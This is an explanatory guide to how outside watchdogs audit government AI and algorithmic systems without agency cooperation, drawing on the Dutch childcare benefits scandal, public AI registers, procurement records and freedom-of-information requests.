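# How Independent Watchdogs Audit Government AI Without Inside Access

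## What is an outside audit of a government AI system?

In an outside audit, people examine a government AI system without the consent or help of the agency that runs it. Practitioners also call this an adversarial audit. Government agencies use AI to help decide whom to investigate for benefit fraud, whom to stop or identify, and whom to detain or turn away at a border. The auditors are NGOs, newsrooms, civil-liberties groups and independent researchers, who can all be called "watchdogs" as long as they are not part of the state.

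The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what is at stake. The Netherlands pays parents part of the cost of daycare in advance and settles the account afterwards. From 2013, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority used a model to pick out claims that probably contained mistakes. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the office could reclaim everything a family had received over one missing signature. Some parents fell into debt or lost their homes. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

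The state is still paying for the benefits scandal. In October 2026, NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* put the budget for redress at close to 12 billion euros and reported that the minister responsible hoped to finish at the end of 2027. In November 2026, a court in The Hague held the State liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), raised the ruling with the government the following week in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. Victim counts are uncertain. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relayed a newspaper investigation whose sources believe that the ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The ministry replied that nobody could say without reassessing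 every file.

The public learned about the model's part in this late and gradually. In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authority kept parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet, and a daycare centre in Almere complained that half its parents had lost their benefit, nearly all of them of foreign origin, as the tax-information service Nextens reported. In July 2017 the tax authority assured the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch claimants and did not use nationality to choose whom to check. Almost two years later the head of the benefits office conceded that the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete. The scandal had become public in 2018, but the regulator did not establish until July 2020, when the model was seven years old, that it had scored parents on whether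 they were Dutch citizens. The regulator judged this discriminatory in its report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

Amnesty does not blame the model for all the harm. Harsh rules and rigid officials caused much of it, and they could have harmed parents even without an algorithm.

### Four kinds of system

The Dutch model was a risk-scoring system. It gave each claim a risk score, a number that estimates how likely an outcome is, in this case that the claim was incorrect. Spain's VioGén is also a risk-scoring system. It assesses the danger to women who report violence by a partner.

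Face and identity matching software compares a photograph, fingerprint or document with stored ones and returns the most likely match. It causes harm when it returns the wrong person. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) write in *Outsider Oversight* that the US standards institute tested face recognition for years without comparing errors between demographic groups. The institute began making that comparison after an outside audit called Gender Shades. It found that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

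Other tools link or search surveillance data so officials can follow a car, a phone or a name across many databases. These tools often overlap with risk scoring. Amnesty found that police in the Dutch city of Roermond combined mass surveillance with risk scores in a project aimed at people from Eastern Europe.

The newest government AI systems are language models, which draft letters and decisions, summarise case files, and sort incoming applications by urgency. They often produce no score. An official who reads a summary may decide the case without considering what it left out.

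### From data to decision

Each of these systems is one part of a process that starts with data and ends with an effect on a person. The Dutch process is unusually well documented because the finance ministry explained the model to parliament in a letter (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021).

Each month the benefits office's computers prepared draft decisions from what parents had reported about income, household and childcare. The office added further data, such as the number of people registered at the address, and entered all of it into the model.

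Staff had built that model in 2013 from indicators and old claims that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. The better an indicator separated the two, the more weight it got. The indicators included distance from home to daycare, income, and Dutch citizenship (yes or no). On a scorecard from May 2018, the citizenship indicator was worth either 8 points or minus 1, and the director of the benefits office confirmed to the regulator that lacking Dutch citizenship raised the risk. The office kept retraining the model on newly handled claims, including those the model had selected. By October 2018, citizenship no longer helped predict mistakes in childcare claims, and the office removed it.

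Out came a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2.

Someone sets a threshold score, and the office flags claims above it, meaning that it selects them for investigation. The benefits office described its rule as flagging every claim above 0.8, then adding those with the next highest scores. The ministry told parliament that the number of checks depended on how many staff were free, so a family with a score near the threshold could be flagged because more staff were free that month.

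The officials who received the flagged claims saw neither the score nor the reason for it. They checked each claim against the legal requirements and, if something looked wrong, asked the parent for documents. If the parent did not send them, or the office failed to record them properly, the office could wrongly cut the benefit.

New claimants could wait months for their first payment. Amnesty wrote that selection led immediately to suspended benefits, but according to the ministry, parents already receiving a benefit kept the old amount while the increase they had requested was on hold. The regulator also described a delay in paying the new amount, which fits the ministry's account better.

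An outsider mainly sees the two ends of this chain. A parent knows what she put on the form and what letter she received, and a daycare centre may notice that many of its families are in trouble at once. They could not see the indicators, weights, scores or threshold. Freedom-of-information (FOI) requests, which are legal demands for records held by a public body, later revealed some of this by producing a profile of the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare claims.

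Amnesty reports that after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 claimants who had that nationality. Officials found these claimants by searching a database, without using the risk model, so even an auditor with the complete model would have missed the investigation.

### What makes an audit an outside one

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, meant to hold someone to account. This definition covers many arrangements, including three in which the agency gives the auditors access. In an internal audit, the agency's own staff examine the system. In a commissioned audit, the agency pays a firm to do it. In a cooperative audit, the agency opens its files to auditors it does not pay, such as a university team.

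The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms both with and without permission, distinguishes two main kinds of audit in its *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide*. In what it calls an internal or second-party audit, independent auditors work with the developers, who supply the data. In an adversarial or third-party audit, an outside party or community studies the system's effects and, as far as possible, how the system works. These auditors depend on observable effects, so they can start only once the system is in use. Eticas does not expect adversarial audits to provide a complete assessment, but they can find particular cases of bias or failure and give regulators questions to ask.

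There is no settled terminology for outside audits. Raji and colleagues point out that "third party" conventionally means an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit, usually working to a fixed standard, and that by this convention the work of journalists and nonprofits barely counts as an audit. Birhane and colleagues simply ask whether the auditor has a contract with the target. For government systems, it makes sense to also ask whether the agency cooperated, since an agency can help an auditor without paying.

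An agency that hands over material in response to a legal demand is not helping with an audit, so the journalists who ran Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model after its release were still outsiders. The Dutch data protection regulator also needed no consent, but it was not an outsider because it is a state body with legal powers. It used them to make four written demands for information, visit the benefits office twice, question staff and examine the computer systems. Amnesty had none of these powers and worked from the regulator's report, parliamentary papers and records of debates. Much of what it could say about the benefits office's model depended on the regulator's access.

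Outside auditors are in a weak position, but Raji and colleagues argue that outside audits avoid a conflict of interest. An organisation that picks and pays its auditor can narrow the questions or withhold the findings. Their examples come mostly from companies, but a ministry that commissions a review of its own model has the same incentives. But Birhane and colleagues note that outsiders struggle to get information, have no special legal protection, and face retaliation and attacks on their methods once they publish.

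### How a state differs from a web platform

Many techniques for outside audits come from research on web platforms, where the auditor can usually see some of what the system does. Eticas suggests asking at the start whether any part of the system is accessible, whether public records about it exist, whether the auditor can reach the people it affects, and whether anyone can observe its inputs or outputs. Auditors of YouTube and TikTok could observe outputs easily because the recommended videos appear on the screen. The outputs of VioGén, Spain's system for partner violence cases, are not visible in this way. Eticas could not get the database, so it used a public record of homicide victims and, with help from a civil-society group, the Ana Bella Foundation, reached women who had been through the system. When every answer is no, Eticas advises filing information requests or looking for organisations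 that can make introductions.

It helps to think of access as a matter of degree:

- public traces only, such as letters, testimony, contracts and press reports
- documents about the system, such as manuals or lists of indicators
- outcome data, meaning records of whom the agency flagged or decided against and what it later found
- black-box access, where the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs but nothing inside the model
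- the model itself, with its weights or code
- the model together with its training data, its live setting and the staff who use it

These steps are not strict, and an auditor may well have outcome data but no manual. People often call government models black boxes, and the Dutch one was opaque even to the officials who worked with it. Outsiders had less access than they would to a black box in the sense used here, because they could not enter a made-up claim and see its score. Researchers test platforms with invented users, called sock puppets, but this is harder to do with a benefits office because inventing a claimant may be illegal.

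The state has a kind of power that a platform lacks. People can leave a video site they dislike, but a parent who needed the childcare benefit had to supply data and documents, and then repay the money when the office demanded it. States also have duties to inform the public that most companies do not. Amnesty cites the UN Human Rights Committee, which recognises a general right of access to information held by public bodies and expects states to publish information proactively and set up procedures for requests. Data protection law lets people demand the data an organisation holds about them, through a subject access request. Parliaments can also press ministers for information. On 27 October 2021, the day after Amnesty's report, a member of parliament asked for the Dutch model. A month later the ministry sent its explanation and more than seventy documents, though it could not promise that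 the set was complete. It did not send the model, saying that a software application cannot be turned into readable documents at the press of a button.

### Three basic measures

When an auditor does get numbers, three measures are common, and an invented example is the easiest way to tell them apart. Groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants, and in each group 100 people have made a mistake in their claim. The system flags 100 people in group A, of whom 30 have made a mistake, and 200 in group B, of whom 50 have.

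| Measure | Group A | Group B | Records needed for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of the group that the system flags | 100 / 1,000 = 10% | 200 / 1,000 = 20% | Number of claimants and number of flags |
| False positive rate: share of people without a mistake whom the system flags | 70 / 900 = 7.8% | 150 / 900 = 16.7% | Result of every check, and the number of mistakes among people never flagged |
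| Precision: share of flagged people who have made a mistake | 30 / 100 = 30% | 50 / 200 = 25% | Number of flags and result of every check |

A person in group B who has done everything right is more than twice as likely to be investigated as a similar person in group A, yet an agency that published only precision could say that its flags are about equally good in both groups. The selection rate is also higher for group B. Group B does not make more mistakes in this example, but an agency that published only selection rates could suggest that it might.

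The false positive rate is the hardest of the three to calculate because its denominator is everyone who made no mistake, whether or not the system flagged them. In group A, that is 900 people, made up of 70 whom the system wrongly flagged and 830 whom it did not flag. (The system also left 900 people unflagged, but that is a different 900, since it includes 70 people whose mistakes nobody caught.) An agency that checks only flagged claims cannot know how many of the unflagged ones contain mistakes.

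The auditor can get around this by assuming that every unflagged claim was correct, which gives rates of 70 / 970, or 7.2%, and 150 / 950, or 15.8%. These are minimum values, and they are close to the true rates when mistakes are rare. A better method is to check a random sample of unflagged claims and estimate how many contain mistakes. The Dutch benefits office did review some randomly selected claims over the years, so it had at least some of the data for such an estimate.

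In the profile of the 1,000 highest Dutch scores, people without Dutch citizenship, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented. The ministry replied that this was partly due to the make-up of the claimant population, since low earners receive the largest benefits, but it could not rule out bias. To determine whether there was bias, an auditor needs more than this partial record, including the number of claimants in each group and the results of the checks.

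The files may not record which group a person belongs to. Since 2014 the Dutch population register has listed only the Dutch nationality of citizens who also hold another, so the tax authority's newer records could not show whether dual nationals were flagged more often than other Dutch people. The results of checks can also be wrong, because a "mistake" in the files is whatever an official recorded as one. When the Dutch office lost a parent's documents and cut her benefit, her correct claim could be recorded as incorrect, which would make the model's precision look better than it was.

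## How do watchdogs find out which AI systems a government uses?

Several governments now publish lists of the AI systems they use, called registers or inventories, and a watchdog would normally start there. When Dutch parents began losing their childcare benefits, there was no public list where they could have found the model that scored them.

### Official registers

The British list uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that public bodies fill in for each tool and publish on the government's website. The government introduced it in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The list grew slowly at first, to 59 records in May 2025, according to Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). It had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing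 transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The same article reports that departments met a target of publishing a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025, though the target did not cover their agencies.

The ATRS is government policy and has no statutory basis, as the minister Ian Murray explained to parliament in February 2026 in an answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament (*Government Departments*, 2026). The government enforces it through processes such as its controls on digital spending. A team that requests money for a relevant tool must commit to publishing a record before the request is approved, but a tool that needs no new money may never go through this check. Murray added that no single mechanism counts all the AI tools in operation, so it is impossible to say what share of them the 125 records cover.

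The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. A model that scores people for benefit eligibility would be covered. But departments may withhold whatever they could refuse to release under freedom of information (FOI) law, and they publish no record of a tool if they would refuse even to confirm that it exists.

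The largest gap is policing, because the mandate does not cover police forces. In its *Response* to an FOI request in September 2024, DSIT, the science department then in charge of the standard, named the only two police records: a tool called DARAT from Hampshire and Thames Valley Police, and an analysis of sexual convictions from West Midlands Police. In 2026 the same police bodies were still the only ones among the 37 publishers in the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records*. Nine of the publishers were local councils, which are also exempt.

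In the United States, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires most federal agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses. The combined inventory for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries. The intelligence agencies and the Defense Department do not have to publish an inventory. Immigration enforcement is included because it is federal, although agencies can withhold sensitive uses. The federal inventory does not cover state and city police or the state offices that decide on food aid and unemployment benefits.

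Canada's federal government released its first AI Register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 entries. They tallied the systems by who uses them, who built them, how far along they are and whether they rely on personal information. They then coded the written descriptions for information about the algorithm, the office procedure around it and the discretion staff keep.

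Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in the register. About 86% of the systems are meant for government employees, and much of the list is office software, but tools that employees operate can still affect the public. Border officers, for example, operate Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review or interpret the flags. Nearly a quarter of all entries do not specify what data the system uses.

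Some systems are missing from Canada's federal AI register, or at least can't be recognised in it. The immigration department processes visitor visas and study and work permits with a tool called Chinook, which researchers and lawyers have criticised for years, but no entry has that name. This may be because the department has maintained that Chinook contains no AI. Even a complete federal register would miss most benefit systems, because the provinces run welfare in Canada.

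The study covers only what agencies wrote in the register. Staff may well have training and review procedures that the form had no place for. But an outsider who has only the register, like the researchers, can't tell whether those procedures exist.

The Dutch national register opened in December 2022, when no law required public bodies to fill it in. Some cities also keep their own registers. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested one city's register, which listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones. They chose the entry for Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and gives caseworkers a recommendation. They used the entry and a few other public documents to map the system and the bodies that oversee it, then asked municipal staff, ombudsman staff and civil-society groups to mark what was missing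 from the map.

One of the ombudsman's staff said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The civil-society participants wanted to know who had carried out the risk assessments, when, and for which version of the software. The register only recorded that the city had done a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment, with a "yes" beside each. They also noticed that the entry stressed the caseworker's final say but didn't describe the conditions in which caseworkers decide, such as whether they have time to disagree with the software.

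Because the city cooperated, the researchers could read the fundamental rights assessment itself, and they found no evidence of a rights violation in it. However, when asked for error measures, the city had replied that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The study had eight participants and covered one tool, and the failures that de Troya and colleagues trace through their map are hypothetical. Still, it shows that a box marked "yes", which is all most outsiders will see, can stand for an assessment with no error rate in it.

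### The European database

The EU's AI Act of 2024 creates a database of high-risk systems, including tools that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim welfare benefits. Companies must register the systems they sell, and public authorities must register the ones they use. An authority's entry must include a summary of the findings of its impact assessments, which the Dutch register lacked.

High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Police and migration authorities do not have to file the assessment summaries even there. A watchdog could therefore look up a benefits model but not one that assesses asylum seekers.

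These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for this class of system until December 2027 at the latest. Under that proposal, European watchdogs would depend on national registers and their own research for at least another year.

### Contracts and other traces

An agency that does not register a system usually still has to pay for it. Public bodies advertise tenders, publish contract awards and report their spending, and these records can reveal a system's purpose and supplier. Agencies may also disclose a system by accident, through a budget line for a new analytics programme or a job advertisement that names the software the new analyst will use. Leaks can expose tools that an agency has never announced. In June 2025, the news site 404 Media used leaked emails to reveal that US immigration agents were identifying people with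 a face recognition app on their phones.

Impact assessments are often more informative than contracts because the agency has to describe what it will do with people's data. *Met Palantir pilot* (Adshead, 2026) used the data protection assessment for a trial of Palantir's Foundry software at London's Metropolitan Police to identify gaps in how the force handled surveillance, transparency and consultation with its own staff.

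Outsiders can learn a lot about a government surveillance system from purchasing records, as a contract at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shows. In September 2026, *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the agency was days away from starting work with a Thomson Reuters subsidiary on a $125 million contract. The service would monitor up to a million people and try to identify potential crime and fraud before they happen.

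The legal group Democracy Forward used a public records request to obtain documents from an earlier contract, under which the defence company CACI provided a "continuous monitoring and alert service" from September 2020 to March 2025. A federal spending database showed that the government had committed about $106 million to it. The released documents were partly redacted and described the data only as coming from "various" and "available" sources, including the deep web. ICE's public request for a successor in 2025 revealed more about the data, because ICE had to tell companies what it wanted. The request listed court records, social media posts, international travel, geolocation and property records, among others.

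The notices also showed how the competition went. More than 50 companies responded to the first inquiry. ICE then changed its requirements and announced in July 2026 that it would buy from Thomson Reuters without competition. It withdrew that plan in August "in response to industry feedback", which it did not publish, and in the end received one offer.

Auditors can also infer how a system works from its price. Spread over four and a half years and a million people, $106 million comes to about $24 per person per year. That is too little to pay analysts to read each person's file regularly, so software must have done most of the monitoring. This inference assumes that ICE monitored the full million people the system could handle, and the actual number may have been lower.

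Wilkinson's account lacks that number and many other facts an auditor would need, including who the people are, how they came to be on the list, what triggers an alert, how often alerts are wrong, and what officers do with them. It is also unclear whether the alerts come from a trained model or from simple rules. On the dates given, about 18 months passed between the two contracts, and the records don't show whether the monitoring continued in that time. When Wilkinson asked about safeguards against misuse, the Department of Homeland Security declined to comment on "law enforcement sensitive methods". Of the degrees of access described earlier, the purchasing records provide public traces and some documents, but no outcome data.

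Because this kind of research is slow, some groups collect the results for others to use. *Search the Data*, the search page of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Atlas of Surveillance, has 15,187 entries on technology used by US police agencies, compiled from open sources. The entries cover face recognition and predictive policing but also body cameras and drones, so the total is not a count of AI systems. In Canada, Western University's TAG Register tracks automated government tools. Das and colleagues cite its finding that the government had published an assessment for only 4% of 303 tools, although federal policy requires agencies to assess automated decision systems and publish the results.

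An Australian project tracks what federal agencies say about their use of AI. Since February 2025 most of these agencies have had to publish a statement on the subject, and ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes many of the statements as hard to find or uninformative. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* explains how the project saves successive versions of each statement and compares the wording, so that an agency cannot drop a promise unnoticed. An AI model summarises the changes. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* (2026), for example, shows that the police added a commitment to human oversight in October 2026. They still withhold detailed use cases.

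### Is the information missing or scattered?

*What do we need to better understand government use of AI?* summarises a 2026 roundtable at which mySociety, a British civic technology charity, put this question to researchers, lawyers, journalists and technologists. Some participants thought that outsiders still lack basic information about which systems governments use. Others replied that much of it is already public in procurement notices, court cases, policy papers and FOI releases, for anyone who knows where to look. They thought the hard part was putting the information together and using it to change decisions.

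mySociety concluded that the two sides were describing different failures, and the cases above bear this out. The ICE records were scattered across a spending database, procurement notices and a lawsuit-minded charity's files, and a reporter could join them up. The Dutch city had its rights assessment but did not publish it. Britain's central government has never counted its AI tools, so no amount of searching will turn up the total. Suppliers hold yet other information that the public body itself may not have. A better search tool would help only with the first of these problems, and for police and immigration systems the others matter more, since those are the areas that registers most often exempt.

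The participants also debated whether it helps to define AI. A strict definition lets agencies avoid disclosing tools that fall outside it, as Chinook may illustrate. Avola, by contrast, only applies written rules but still appears in the Dutch city's register as a high-risk system. mySociety suggests asking what a tool does, how people use its output and whom it affects.

### Informal use by staff

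Registers list tools that an organisation has adopted for a purpose, and are not designed to record an official's use of a chatbot to summarise a file. The ATRS policy explicitly excludes occasional use of language models by individual civil servants, such as using Microsoft Copilot to transcribe and summarise internal meetings. The government reasons that such use involves no significant decision and no contact with the public.

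That is reasonable for a staff meeting, but the boundary is hard to maintain. The mySociety participants discussed an AI transcription tool in social care, where the transcript of a conversation with a family can later influence a decision about a child. The ATRS policy would require a department to register a tool that summarises submissions from the public for officials who then make a decision. The same software can therefore fall inside or outside the rules depending on what an employee pastes into it.

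Agencies themselves may not know where they use AI. In *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, Thomas (November 2026) reported that the British defence ministry leaves it to individual staff to verify AI-generated information. The ministry publishes on the ATRS site, but it can meet its duty to register tools and still be unable to tell an outsider which of its policy papers staff wrote with a language model's help.

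### Making registration enforceable

Orders from government leaders alone have not filled the registers. An official who oversaw the ATRS told the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, that ministers' backing did not mean teams would submit their records straight away. She said her unit had to develop a plan for engaging departments.

In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords proposed an amendment that would legally require police forces to disclose any algorithmic tool that might affect a person's rights or freedoms (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). *Demand Limits on Police AI*, from the civil-liberties group Liberty, goes further. It calls for an independent regulator to enforce transparency and a right for people to know when AI has assisted a decision about them.

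The UK government has chosen to create a registry of police AI tools without a new statutory duty. According to its *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a new national centre called PoliceAI will publish what each tool does, why forces use it, what risks they have identified and how they reduce them. The government "expects" all chief constables to complete the registry and promises to act if they do not, but does not say how. It also expects the disclosure rules to follow the exemptions in FOI law. If they do, a force could keep a tool out of the registry on the same grounds it can already use to refuse an FOI request about it.

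## What can freedom-of-information requests obtain, and on what grounds are they refused?

An FOI request can obtain records that no register contains, such as an agency's own test of whether its model flags some groups more than others. In most countries anyone can send a request without giving a reason. But the agency first decides what to release, and the requester may spend years disputing that decision.

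### What to ask for, and in what order

Between 2021 and 2023, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports sent public bodies more than 100 requests about welfare-fraud algorithms. Its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) explains that the reporters mainly wanted the data used to train each model, the file containing the trained model, and the code. They rarely got them. The Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) lists the records an auditor can request and how hard each one is to get.

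| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection or privacy impact assessment | Which data the system uses and which risks the agency admits | Easy |
| Caseworker handbook | What staff know about the scores, and how their decisions feed back into the system | Easy |
| Technical documentation | How the developers built the system | Medium |
| Performance evaluations | How well the system does its job, and by what measure | Medium |
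| List of input variables | Whether the model uses protected traits or obvious proxy variables | Medium |
| Source code | Which choices the developers made deliberately | Hard |
| Model file | Which groups get higher scores | Hard |
| Training data | Whether the cases the model learned from are representative | Very hard |

The source code contains the instructions for preparing data and training the model, while the model file contains the result of that training. Nobody can calculate a score without the model file, so an agency can release all its code and still keep outsiders from testing the model.

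The reporters usually began by asking the press office what software the agency used, what it was called, what data went into it and whether a company supplied it. They used the answers to make the formal request more precise, so the agency had less reason to reject it as too broad. The answers also gave them an idea of how cooperative the agency would be.

If an agency seemed reluctant, the reporters split their request into parts. At a mySociety event, Gabriel Geiger, who led the work, described three rounds. He first asks for documents that any large IT project should have, such as impact assessments, contracts and the codebook, which describes each field in the database. Next he asks for staff manuals, performance evaluations, and the full list of variables with their weights, and last for the code, model file and training data. He said an agency that receives all of these requests in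 one letter will often end the conversation. If it refuses only the last round, the requester already has documents to publish from.

Amnesty International's *Template request for information on the [X] algorithm(s) decision making system*, from December 2025, covers much of the same ground but also requests raw counts. It asks the agency how many people receive the benefit, how many the model did and did not classify as high risk, how many high-risk cases were investigated, and what the investigators decided, all broken down by gender, income, nationality and ethnicity. An auditor can use these counts to calculate the selection rate and precision for each group without relying on the agency's percentages.

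The template includes a request for the model's confusion matrix, a table that counts right and wrong predictions for flagged and unflagged claims, to obtain the false positive rate. Half of the table covers unflagged claims, so a requester should also ask for the results of any random checks.

Sending Amnesty's whole template at once would go against Geiger's advice, and Amnesty describes the questions as a sample to adapt. The wording also has to fit the country, and Geiger said he wasted a lot of time early on by sending the same template everywhere. British law lets people ask open questions, such as what a piece of software is called, while Dutch requesters have to ask for a specific document.

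### What happens after a refusal

In Britain a public body normally has 20 working days to answer a request. A requester who disagrees with the answer can ask the same body to review it, then complain to the Information Commissioner, who regulates FOI, and finally go to a tribunal. In France the requester goes first to an advisory commission, whose opinions do not bind the agency, and then to an administrative court. Spain has a transparency council whose decisions either side can challenge in court. In the United States, a requester seeking federal records can appeal within the agency and then sue.

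Requesters can also negotiate while an appeal is running. Lighthouse's reporters did this with Rotterdam, and they believe the formal procedure alone would never have got them the model file.

### How often agencies answer

For an early study, *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the American law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 requests to public agencies in 23 states about six widely used predictive programs. In almost every case, they did not get enough information to see which policy choices the program embodied and whether it was useful and fair. The biggest problem was that agencies often had never produced records of what the program was for or how well it worked, or had never obtained the details from its supplier. Companies' claims of trade secrecy were a smaller problem.

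A more recent British count covers only the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British welfare benefits. Morgan Currie and Alli Spring of the University of Edinburgh searched WhatDoTheyKnow, a website where people make FOI requests in public, for requests about automation and benefit fraud. They found 51 sent to the DWP. The department answered seven in full and 24 in part, refused 16, and replied to the other four that it did not hold the information. Currie presented the results at the mySociety event.

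Requesters got everything they asked for in about one case in seven. The 24 partial answers probably make the department look more open than it was, because it redacted some documents so heavily that little remained beyond the names of systems. The sample is also incomplete, since keyword searches miss some requests and the site does not include those sent privately.

Currie and Spring also found that, in all cases but one, the DWP released its data protection impact assessments only after the requester had complained to the Information Commissioner. Other people who asked for the same documents but did not complain did not get them.

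Lighthouse also had poor results, although it never published a full tally. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its algorithm's code.

The American and British counts reflect different difficulties. Many of the US agencies were local bodies that had bought a program and knew little about it, so even a willing official had little to hand over. The DWP, which builds and tests its own models, had the records but chose to withhold them, so requesters could at least appeal against the refusal.

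### The grounds for refusal

**Trade secrets.** When a company supplied the system, the agency or the company may argue that disclosure would help competitors. Jake Hurfurt of the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch faced this argument when he investigated software that British councils used to score people applying for housing benefit. Applicants with high scores had to provide more evidence. The main supplier, Xantura, withheld the full list of characteristics behind the scores even from the councils, partly because they were subject to FOI law.

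Hurfurt got around part of this by asking a few dozen councils for the same papers. Each released slightly different documents, which together gave a detailed picture of how the software worked. He still regards commercial secrecy as a legitimate exemption and doubts that bankrupting a company by publishing its secrets would serve the public interest. He would prefer stricter rules when the state buys such systems.

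Requesters can often avoid the dispute by asking for records that the agency wrote itself. Essex Police, for example, had face recognition software made by the Israeli firm Corsight. According to Hurfurt, the force's equality assessment for the software relied on an assessment of a different company's algorithm. He could establish that without seeing any of Corsight's code.

The DWP's most common reason for refusal was protecting law-enforcement methods. Section 31 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act lets a public body withhold information that would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. The body must also show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the interest in disclosure. A requester can reply that the agency has to make this case for each piece of information. A model's weights might help a fraudster, but it is much harder to see how its error rate for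 disabled claimants would.

Agencies can refuse requests on privacy grounds. Training data usually consists of people's personal files, which an agency is right to protect. A table of results can also identify someone if it shows, for example, that only one person of a certain nationality was under investigation in a small town. But auditors rarely need names. They can ask for totals with the smallest groups merged, for the codebook, or for synthetic data, which consists of invented records with statistical patterns similar to the real ones. Rotterdam created a synthetic dataset for Lighthouse. Synthetic data is a weaker substitute because a model trained on it will not exactly match the city's.

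An agency may respond that **no record exists**, since FOI laws generally cover information it already has and do not oblige it to do new research. If nobody tested a model for bias, there are no test results to release. That answer can still be useful, because it shows that the agency deployed the system without checking. Sometimes, though, the agency finds nothing because the requester used the wrong name. Quoting the agency's own words helps, and many of the requests that Currie and Spring collected quoted a line from the DWP's annual report.

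British departments can refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £600, or 24 hours of work. They can also combine the costs of similar requests that one person sends within 60 working days, so someone who splits a request into rounds, as Geiger recommends, may have to space them out. In Ireland, Lighthouse had to spend scarce money on fees. Dutch agencies commonly take six months to reply, so three rounds could last a year and a half, and the agency may have replaced the model by then.

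### Does disclosure help people cheat?

Agencies that refuse requests on law-enforcement grounds argue that people who know how a model works will change what they tell the agency to avoid being flagged. This is plausible for some kinds of information. If a benefits office checks every expense claim above €500 and publishes that threshold, some people will claim €499.

Risk models are usually harder to game. Lighthouse's reporters told Rotterdam that most of the characteristics in its model were impossible or nearly impossible to change. Age was the most influential characteristic. In the Pulitzer Center account, the reporters call the argument that disclosure would let people game the system "completely baseless" for the algorithms they investigated.

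Claimants could have changed some of the 315 inputs to Rotterdam's model, which included how often a person had emailed the city and whether they played sports. A fraudster could have stopped sending emails, for example, but an honest claimant who feared an investigation would have had the same reason to do so. To game a model, a fraudster needs to change an input that has a large weight and that the agency cannot check against other records, such as tax data. An agency that refuses disclosure because claimants could game its model could say which variables meet both conditions.

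The argument is weaker still for other records. Nobody can use a fairness test to lower their own score. A fraudster can learn little about the current model from a retired one, unless the agency kept the same variables and weights. And if the agency selects some claims at random, even a person with a very low score risks a check.

There is little direct evidence on whether people cheat after disclosure. Lighthouse put its Rotterdam materials online, but the city had stopped using the model's scores to select people in 2021. France may offer a better test, because its family benefits fund has published a model that it still uses. Cnaf (2026) reported that the fund detected 508.8 million euros of fraud in 2025, the last year before publication, up from 449.2 million in 2024. If that figure falls in 2026, it will be hard to say why, because the fund introduced a new model the same month it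 published the code.

### The UK Department for Work and Pensions

At first, the DWP disclosed almost nothing. In July 2019 the campaign group Privacy International asked it how suspected benefit fraud came to its attention, and asked for the name of the "cutting-edge artificial intelligence" it had advertised in its annual report. Privacy International's *Shedding light on the DWP Part 2* describes the exchange that followed.

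The DWP did not answer until January 2020, when it mentioned tips from the public and a system for matching and analysing data. Privacy International then asked for the system's code, the categories of data it used and the criteria that led to a flag. The DWP refused on the ground that disclosure would prejudice the prevention and detection of fraud and crime. In March 2020 it replied that the cutting-edge AI had no specific name and that techniques such as machine learning were still in development, so part of what the group had asked for may not have existed yet.

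By 2022 the DWP was using predictive models that compare new claimants with people who committed fraud in the past. The first, the Advances model, assesses people who apply for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. People kept requesting details, often after a new annual report. In 2023 the Information Commissioner warned the department that it risked contempt of court for not releasing more. Hurfurt recalled at the mySociety event that in one tribunal case the DWP had even begun to cite national security, an argument he called nonsense.

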